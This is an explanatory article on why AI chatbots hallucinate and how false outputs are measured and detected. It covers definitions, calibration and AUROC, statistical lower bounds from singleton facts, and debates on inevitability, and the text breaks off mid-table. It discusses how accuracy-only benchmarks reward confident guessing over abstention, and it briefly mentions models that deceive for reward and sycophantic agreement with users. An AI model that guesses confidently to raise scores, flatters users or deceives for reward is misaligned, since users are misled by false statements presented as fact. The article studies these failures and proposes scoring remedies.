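# Hallucination in AI chatbots: what causes false outputs and how they can be detected

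## What counts as a hallucination, and how a chatbot produces an answer

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from May 2025, when the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai is the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon University, 2002. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001. None of the models searched the web.

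Each reply looks correct, with a likely topic for a computer scientist, a real university and a specific year. A reader who didn't already know the answer would see no reason in the wording to check it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's post about the paper, reports a variant in which one chatbot gave three different titles, again all wrong.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

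A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute probabilities for text. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has about 600 billion parameters.

Before a chatbot's model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The name DEEPSEEK becomes the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, the replies in ten trials were "2" or "3", though the name has only one. The researchers cite tokens as one of the obstacles, because the model doesn't receive individual letters.

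From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. No step in this loop checks the text generated so far against facts about the world.

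A chatbot usually picks the next token partly by chance, which is called sampling. Suppose three months could follow "was born in", with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable month. A setting called temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to total 100%. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability. With top-p at 0.8, the third month drops out. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, ran their models with greedy decoding and with temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, each at top-p values of 0.80 and 0.95.

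Sampling explains why a chatbot can give several answers to one question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, instructing it to reply only if the date was known. The answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If no date has a high probability, separate draws tend to produce different dates. Greedy decoding would remove the variety but not make the date right.

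The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers show the model a huge collection of text and adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to the text that comes next. They do this by reducing cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one given 1% adds 4.6. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

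Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The usual methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example dialogues. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

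Many chatbots also use retrieval. A search program finds documents relevant to the question and adds passages from them to the model's input, and the model then generates tokens as before. The model can now take facts from the passages instead of relying on its parameters, but its output still may not match the passages. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of Freedonia. The retrieved page describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film with no capital, but the answer names a city called Freedstadt.

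### True of the world, or true to the document

The Freedonia answer is false, and it also contradicts the retrieved page. The first fault is one of factuality, which is whether a statement is true of the world. The second is one of faithfulness, which is whether the document that the chatbot was given or retrieved supports the statement. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the chatbot replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is factual but not faithful, so a researcher who works on summaries might call it a hallucination, while one who works on general questions might not.

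According to Liu and colleagues, the term "hallucination" came into use for machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers studying automatic summaries then applied it to any passage the original document did not support, even a true one. When people began asking language models questions without supplying a document, the term came to include false statements in general.

An older division, from research on summarization, separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source document, and an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. In an example from *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), the document reports an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake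 to 2015 has an intrinsic hallucination, and a summary that adds a flood has an extrinsic one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls additions that are true factual hallucinations and says they could improve a summary.

The division is awkward to apply to a chatbot that has no source document. Kalai and colleagues count the wrong number of Ds as intrinsic, because the error contradicts the user's prompt, and use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defines extrinsic hallucinations by the training data alone and excludes factuality from the definition. A model whose training data end in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date, since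 Paris held the Games in 2024, but it agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination under this definition. A description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, would be a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality.

The narrower definition is useful in practice because it separates errors that need different remedies. Fresh documents can correct the Tokyo answer. The Storyhouse answer calls for abstention (declining to answer), which prevents an invention but adds no knowledge. However, outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, and even Bang and colleagues have to assume that Wikipedia is in the training data of most advanced models. The broader definition better suits someone reading the answers, for whom Tokyo is just as false as Storyhouse and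 comes with just as little warning. Kalai and colleagues observe that the two definitions agree in one idealized case, when the training data contain only true statements, because no false output can then have support in them.

Liu and colleagues try to settle the matter by requiring anyone who tests a chatbot to state what counts as the reference (a document, a database, the real world), which part of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The tester then splits the answer into claims, the smallest parts that can be true or false on their own, and marks each one true, false or unknown. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, an article reports that a company had revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations. A summary that gives the right revenue but says the company exceeded expectations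 has one true claim and one false one.

This makes results from different tests easier to compare, but it does not remove the dispute. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a claim that nobody can check counts as unknown rather than as a hallucination. The researchers who studied summaries would count it as an extrinsic hallucination if the document did not support it. Anyone who reads that a product "reduces hallucinations by 40%" therefore needs to know which reference the testers used and how they counted unsupported claims.

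### Confident errors and expressed uncertainty

How a chatbot words an answer matters, as well as whether the answer is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. DeepSeek made a confident error, answering "Perfect Guard Group Buy" with no hint of doubt. If it had replied "I am not sure, but maybe Perfect Guard Group Buy", the guess would still have been wrong, but the user would have had a reason to check it. Expressed uncertainty includes both hedged guesses like this and abstentions such as "I don't know".

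Kim and colleagues argue that only confident errors should be called hallucinations, because they give the reader no cue that something is wrong. Of the 91 papers they examined with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey of 24 of the first authors, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. Without that separation, a detection method can score well by picking out replies that already admit doubt, which affects how one reads published scores.

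Confidence here refers only to the wording. A chatbot can state a date without hedging even when the model gave that date a low probability, and several detection methods depend on this mismatch.

### Other names and neighbouring faults

According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a hallucination in psychiatry is a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus. A chatbot that gives a wrong dissertation title has not perceived anything, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, called for a more precise metaphor. "Confabulation" is the clinical word for false accounts that fill a gap in memory without intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) lists three advantages of the term: it does not suggest that the software has senses or consciousness, it is less likely to offend people with mental illness, and it signals a lack of malice.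 In *ChatGPT*, a 2023 editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, Emsley preferred "fabrications and falsifications". "Fabrication" suits invented references and data particularly well.

None of these words has a settled meaning either. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the sampling. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, an error that remains under every rewording and sampling setting they try. Clearer terms are "recoverable" for errors that disappear under some rewording and "persistent" for errors that do not.

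Hallucinating is different from lying, which means asserting something one does not believe in order to deceive. A model can produce a false title without that aim, and *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* makes the same point about invented sources. The literature also describes models that deceive in pursuit of a reward, but *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* puts those cases in a separate category.

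Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's agreeing with the user in order to please, which depends on what the user has said. For example, a chatbot may give the right date in answer to a neutral question, then a wrong one after the user insists on it. The wrong date is also a hallucination, because it is a false statement presented as fact. But sycophancy can occur without hallucination, since flattery about a poor essay need not contain any checkable claim. Opinion misalignment, a difference between a model's answers to survey questions and the public's, involves no factual error.

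### Four measures of confidence and detection

Detection studies report their results in a few standard measures, which a small invented example can explain. In the example, a chatbot answers ten questions without hedging. A detector estimates the probability that each answer is right, called its confidence, and flags any answer with a confidence below 30%.

| Answer | Confidence | In fact | Flag |
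|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | true | no |
| 2 | 90% | true | no |
| 3 | 85% | false | no |
| 4 | 70% | true | no |
| 5 | 60% | true | no |
| 6 | 35% | false | no |
| 7 | 25% | true | yes |
| 8 | 20% | false | yes |
| 9 | 15% | false | yes |
| 10 | 5% | false | yes |

Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the answers are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. In the table, the first five answers have an average confidence of 80%, and four are true. The last five average 20%, and one is true. By this rough check the confidences are well calibrated, although ten answers are far too few to establish that in practice.

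Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false. If a detector flags four answers and three are false, its precision is 75%. Recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags. If there are five false answers in total and it flags three, its recall is 60%. When a study splits answers into separate claims, the same measures apply to the claims.

Precision and recall both depend on the cut-off. To catch answer 3, the confident error at 85%, the detector would have to flag everything below 90%. Recall would rise to 100%, but the detector would then flag eight answers, three of them true, and precision would fall to 62.5%.

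AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single cut-off. The curve plots the share of false answers caught against the share of true answers wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. The area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one. For example, five false and five true answers make 25 pairs. If the false answer has the lower confidence in 21 of them, the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

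A detector can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC. If it gave all ten answers a confidence of 50%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them are true. But its AUROC would be only 0.5, because identical scores cannot separate true answers from false ones.

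## Why learning from text produces false statements

The internet contains many false statements, and a model trained on text from it will reproduce some of them. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model, which has had no post-training, would produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true.

The claim that learning from text produces false statements needs a proof, because some models never make them. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random passages from error-free text. But both are bad at the task of pretraining, which is to give a high probability to new text from the same source as the training text. A model that matched the source perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractically large amount of training text. The proof covers the models that developers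 can build, which fit the source fairly well after training on a finite amount of text.

### Generating a text and judging one

The researchers compare generating text with a yes-or-no problem they call Is-It-Valid, in which a program decides whether a given text is valid or an error. A model that generates only valid texts has in effect solved this problem too, because it avoids every error it could have produced. They therefore argue that generating only valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid.

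The researchers take a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish, and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood, while V can include "I don't know". The training text comes from a probability distribution, p, in which errors have zero probability. The trained model has its own distribution, q.

Half of the texts in an Is-It-Valid test are valid ones drawn from p, and half are errors picked from E at random. To use a language model as the classifier, one looks up the probability q(x) that it gives to a text x. If q(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the classifier answers "valid", and otherwise it answers "error". This takes no extra training, because a language model already computes the probability of any text. For every model, the following bound then holds:

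error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text generated by the model belongs to E.
- The misclassification rate is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that q gives to the texts above the threshold and the total that p gives to the same texts.

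A birthday that is missing from the training text is a simple example. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. Suppose the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold. The classifier then labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

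The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's only mistakes are errors that it accepts as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Each error therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Below the threshold, the classifier's only mistake is to reject valid texts. If p gives these texts a total probability of b, they make up b/2 of the test and so contribute b to twice the misclassification rate. By the definition of δ, the model generates texts from below the threshold with a probability of at least b − δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the model generates errors from below the threshold with a probability of at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two parts gives the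 bound. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for chatbots that respond to prompts, which uses the largest number of valid responses and the smallest number of wrong responses that any prompt has.

### Why miscalibration should be small after pretraining

If δ is large, the right-hand side of the bound can fall to zero or below, and the bound then no longer implies that the model will make any errors. The argument therefore depends on pretraining keeping δ small.

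Suppose texts above the threshold make up 60% of the training distribution but 70% of what the model generates, so δ is 0.10. One could multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by a number s and then rescale all the probabilities to total 100%. At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to s is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, the same as δ. Because the slope is positive, making s slightly smaller than 1 would reduce the cross-entropy. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy, so it should not produce a model with a large δ if the network is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment.

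A small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite learning nothing.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and the match worsened after reinforcement learning. However, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), the earlier paper this argument builds on, notes that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over the statements a model generates.

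### Facts that appear only once

The bound implies high error rates only where it is hard to tell valid statements from invalid ones. A model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, and contrast them with systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which no one could work out without having read about it.

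The next step is to estimate how many arbitrary facts the training text has missed. Alan Turing found a way to do this, now called the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has an estimated 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. Many one-off catches suggest that the sample is far from complete.

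The singleton rate applies this to facts. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. For example, if ten examples give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. An example that says "I don't know" counts towards the total but cannot be a singleton.

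For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right answer and an abstention.

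Training would produce the same model whatever the date of a birthday missing from the data, so the proof in the Kalai and colleagues supplement treats the date as if it were drawn at random after training. A classifier fixed before the draw can be right only by chance. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least about half of the missing share, the probability that a question has an answer that the training data lack. The general bound doubles this to the whole missing share, which the singleton rate estimates.

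With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates for each birthday, the bound works out as follows:

| | A billion training examples | A million training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.00% | 20.00% |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Subtract (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 0.50% | 11.79% |
| Lower bound before δ | 18.95% | 7.66% |

The third row allows for bad luck in the sample. With 100,000 examples, this allowance would be about 33%, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Miscalibration lowers the bound further. If δ were 5 percentage points, the bound for a billion examples would be about 14%. The researchers summarize the result by saying that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear once. That summary is therefore an approximation for very large and well-fitted models.

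The proof also assumes that the training examples are question-and-answer pairs in which each question appears as often as users ask it. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but they expect more errors when the assumption doesn't hold.

No proof could raise the bound much above the singleton rate, because a calibrated model can have an error rate close to it. The supplement to the paper by Kalai and colleagues describes one that memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses at random. With a billion examples and the same birthdays, its error rate is at most about 20%.

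Collecting more text may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once. The 2024 paper had already linked the hallucination rate to these single-appearance facts, which it calls monofacts, but its model had no prompts and no way to abstain. The later work adds prompts and abstention, and derives the result from the Is-It-Valid problem.

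### Testing the singleton account

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate of training data to test how it relates to the rate of false output. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 records from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

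A hallucination rate of half the singleton rate can be consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose together with the singleton rate. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship better than it supports any exact figure. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied considerably between models and datasets, so they treat the bound as a guide rather than an equation to confirm.

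They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer hallucinations. The theory also implies that a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated. To test this, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each in the last part of training, at a singleton rate of about 28%. The smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%, probably because repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generates them more often and doubtful ones less often.

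With repetition, the model's accuracy at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed roughly level, whereas it kept improving slowly under ordinary training. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and repetition at the start of training reduced them by only 8–10%. Modern chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what developers could gain.

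All four models are small and old, and they learned artificial facts in fine-tuning instead of from web text in pretraining. The published version also lists Kalai and Vempala as reviewers. More recently, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties (*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*). They counted a set of chemical elements as a singleton if it appeared in only one training example. When they tested the model on materials held back from the same database, a higher singleton rate led to more hallucinations, as the theory predicts.

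It also led to more correct formulas that were not in the training data. Kalai and Vempala's analysis almost rules this out because it treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays, but in chemistry the known materials make some untested formulas more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that if each plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, a model will on average produce one discovery for every hallucination among them. Training a model never to go beyond its data would therefore remove correct new answers as well as false ones.

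### Other causes, and the problem of invented references

Validity can also be hard to judge for reasons other than missing facts, and the general bound covers those cases too. DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong counts of the Ds in DEEPSEEK because it was badly suited to the task, partly due to how it splits text into tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets 1. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues infer that V3 is a poorer model for this task.

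Trigram models, a kind of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s, show the problem in an extreme form. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. It cannot complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" correctly, because both prompts end in the same two words. If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only choices and the two prompts are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

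The researchers also cite unsuitable models to explain why chatbots so often invent books and articles, which the singleton account has difficulty explaining. A real publication seldom appears only once in the training text, because its authors list it on their websites and CVs, other authors cite it, and indexes record it. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and so should the hallucination rate that it predicts.

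Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton rate gives only a lower bound, so a higher rate of invented references does not contradict it. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, even one built from the same training text. Kalai and Vempala had similarly suggested that the parameters may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else the model has learned. If so, looking references up in a database should help even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

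This answer is consistent with the theory, but saying that "the model is poor at this" comes close to restating the problem. The theory's main attraction is that one can predict a minimum error rate for birthdays by counting singletons. References have no comparable quantity to count, so the singleton account explains invented books much less well than invented birthdays.

A model that learns to imitate text can also imitate the errors in it. Researchers call the results "imitative falsehoods", and they include conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues don't analyze this mechanism formally, because it is obvious, but they cite studies in which models repeated errors from their training data. Post-training reduces some of these errors. Training text also goes out of date, as in the example of the Tokyo Olympics.

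Unfamiliar questions can also lead to false statements. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in the training text and may lead some models to a wrong answer. Other prompts have no true completion because they assume something that doesn't exist, such as Kalai and Vempala's "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A model trained on ordinary text will tend to continue with names, because writers who begin a sentence this way seldom break off to say they have no idea. A later section describes circuits in some models that respond to familiar names and affect whether the model answers.

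Finally, some problems are too hard to compute. If a user asks a chatbot to decrypt a message protected by strong encryption, no amount of training text will let it find the answer in a reasonable time, and any specific reply is almost certain to be wrong. Even a simple task, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, can become impractical. There are 2ⁿ such strings, which is more than a billion when n is 30. A model can still avoid a false statement by saying that it cannot do the task.

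### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. They imagine a formal world in which a function f assigns exactly one correct output to every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input.

The proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines f so that f and h₀ give different outputs for s₀, f and h₁ give different outputs for s₁, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. If f instead differs on each input from every model listed up to that point, every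 model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. Better training or more data cannot help, because the list already includes the improved models.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and say "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala also warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, though the title of their 2024 paper may suggest it is.

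The bound allows a model to abstain, because abstaining raises δ. Suppose the training text gives a date in response to 90% of birthday questions and "I don't know" in response to the other 10%. A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% where the training text gives it 10%, so δ is 90 percentage points. Twice its misclassification rate is also 90%, and the bound falls just below zero.

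The two groups define "hallucination" differently. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean a plausible falsehood, and they treat "I don't know" as a valid response. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, any output other than the single correct one is a hallucination, including "I don't know" whenever f gives an answer. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They restrict their practical conclusion to useful models, which eventually answer a question from outside their training data.

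Xu and colleagues show that every model errs in some possible world, which is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' result that some model does not err in the actual world. For example, the calculator would give a wrong answer in a world where f assigned 12 to "3 + 8", but in the actual world f assigns it 11. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to models that receive information about f from other sources, as many chatbots now do through search engines and calculators.

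Even infinitely many errors may not matter in practice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions more than a million characters long, and hardly anyone asks them. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes. They conclude that chatbots hallucinate in practice because of their data or algorithms, not because of the limits of computation. But "enough" may be far more data than anyone has, and the singleton bound applies to the finite collections that developers use.

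Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's simplified setting to study how often a model produces statements that are not in its training data, which they call innovation. True statements are rare in this setting, and nothing distinguishes an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. Almost every new statement is therefore false, whether or not the model is calibrated, and more training data alone cannot change that. To avoid hallucinating, a model has to stop innovating, for example by repeating only what it has seen. This conclusion depends on the assumption that unseen truths look just like falsehoods. The assumption holds for birthdays but not for arithmetic, and the experiments with materials suggest that it does not hold for chemistry either.

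A different researcher named Xu objects to the diagonal proof but accepts its conclusion. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) argues that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer, and that real inputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them. Xu instead bases the conclusion on the need to generalize. A system that abstained on everything it had not memorized would only be a database, so a useful system has to generalize to new situations, and past experience never guarantees that a generalization will hold. For example, a system that has learned "1 + 1 = 2" and "x × 2 = x + x" should be able to work out 1 × 2 without having seen the answer.

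This is a fair criticism of the database and calculator, which avoid errors by answering very few questions. But it does not justify confidently guessing a stranger's birthday, because there is no pattern to generalize from. A chatbot could calculate 1 × 2 and still decline to give the birthday, although developers have little reason to train it that way when tests reward guessing.

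## Why further training leaves chatbots guessing

The lower bound on false statements applies to base models, and a chatbot can stay below it by abstaining when unsure. Developers can teach chatbots to do this in post-training, yet chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to the tests that developers use to compare models, most of which give points for lucky guesses and none for "I don't know".

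### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues use the example of a birthday in OpenAI's post. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over 10,000 such questions a model that always guessed would score about 27 points, while one that always abstained would score zero. The guessing model's 9,973 or so false dates would not lower its score.

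The same holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one plausible answer must have some chance of being right, and giving that answer is better than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, for example, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, gives a faulty fix the same score as an admission that the model has no solution. The tenth test, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a partly false answer.

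Ranking models by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, can favor a model that guesses over one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. The newer GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time and wrong 20.8% of the time, because it abstained on most questions. An accuracy leaderboard would put o4-mini first even though it gave more than three times as many false answers.

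### Penalties for wrong answers

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, the penalty should therefore be

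L = t/(1 − t)

The table works this out for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.20 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 9 = −3.00 | abstain |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.

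Giving partial credit for abstaining also rewards a model for abstaining when it is unsure. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.60 by answering and 0.75 by abstaining.

Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Students know the rule before they start, but researchers who penalize language models for errors have mostly not stated it in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose stating it. For example, a question could include an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, followed by the points for each outcome. One model can then adapt to the stated threshold and do well at every level. If the threshold is hidden, a model that rarely answers when unsure will do better under a high penalty and one that often does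 will do better under a low penalty, so no imperfect model is best in general. Kalai and colleagues also want these rules added to the main tests instead of a few separate hallucination tests, which developers can ignore.

### An experiment with hidden and stated rules

Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The researchers wanted to know whether a developer who looked only at test scores would adopt this consistency check.

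They ran the experiment first with the scoring rule hidden and then with the rule stated in each question. The stated rules used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the answers as right, wrong or not attempted.

The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores. With the rule hidden and no penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.49, which is its accuracy. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the same answers scored 0.05. The difference, 0.44, is the share of answers that were wrong. With the consistency check, the scores were 0.42 and 0.28, so 14% of the answers were wrong. In the table, each arrow points from the figure without the check to the figure with it.

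| Model | Right, rule hidden | Wrong, rule hidden | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
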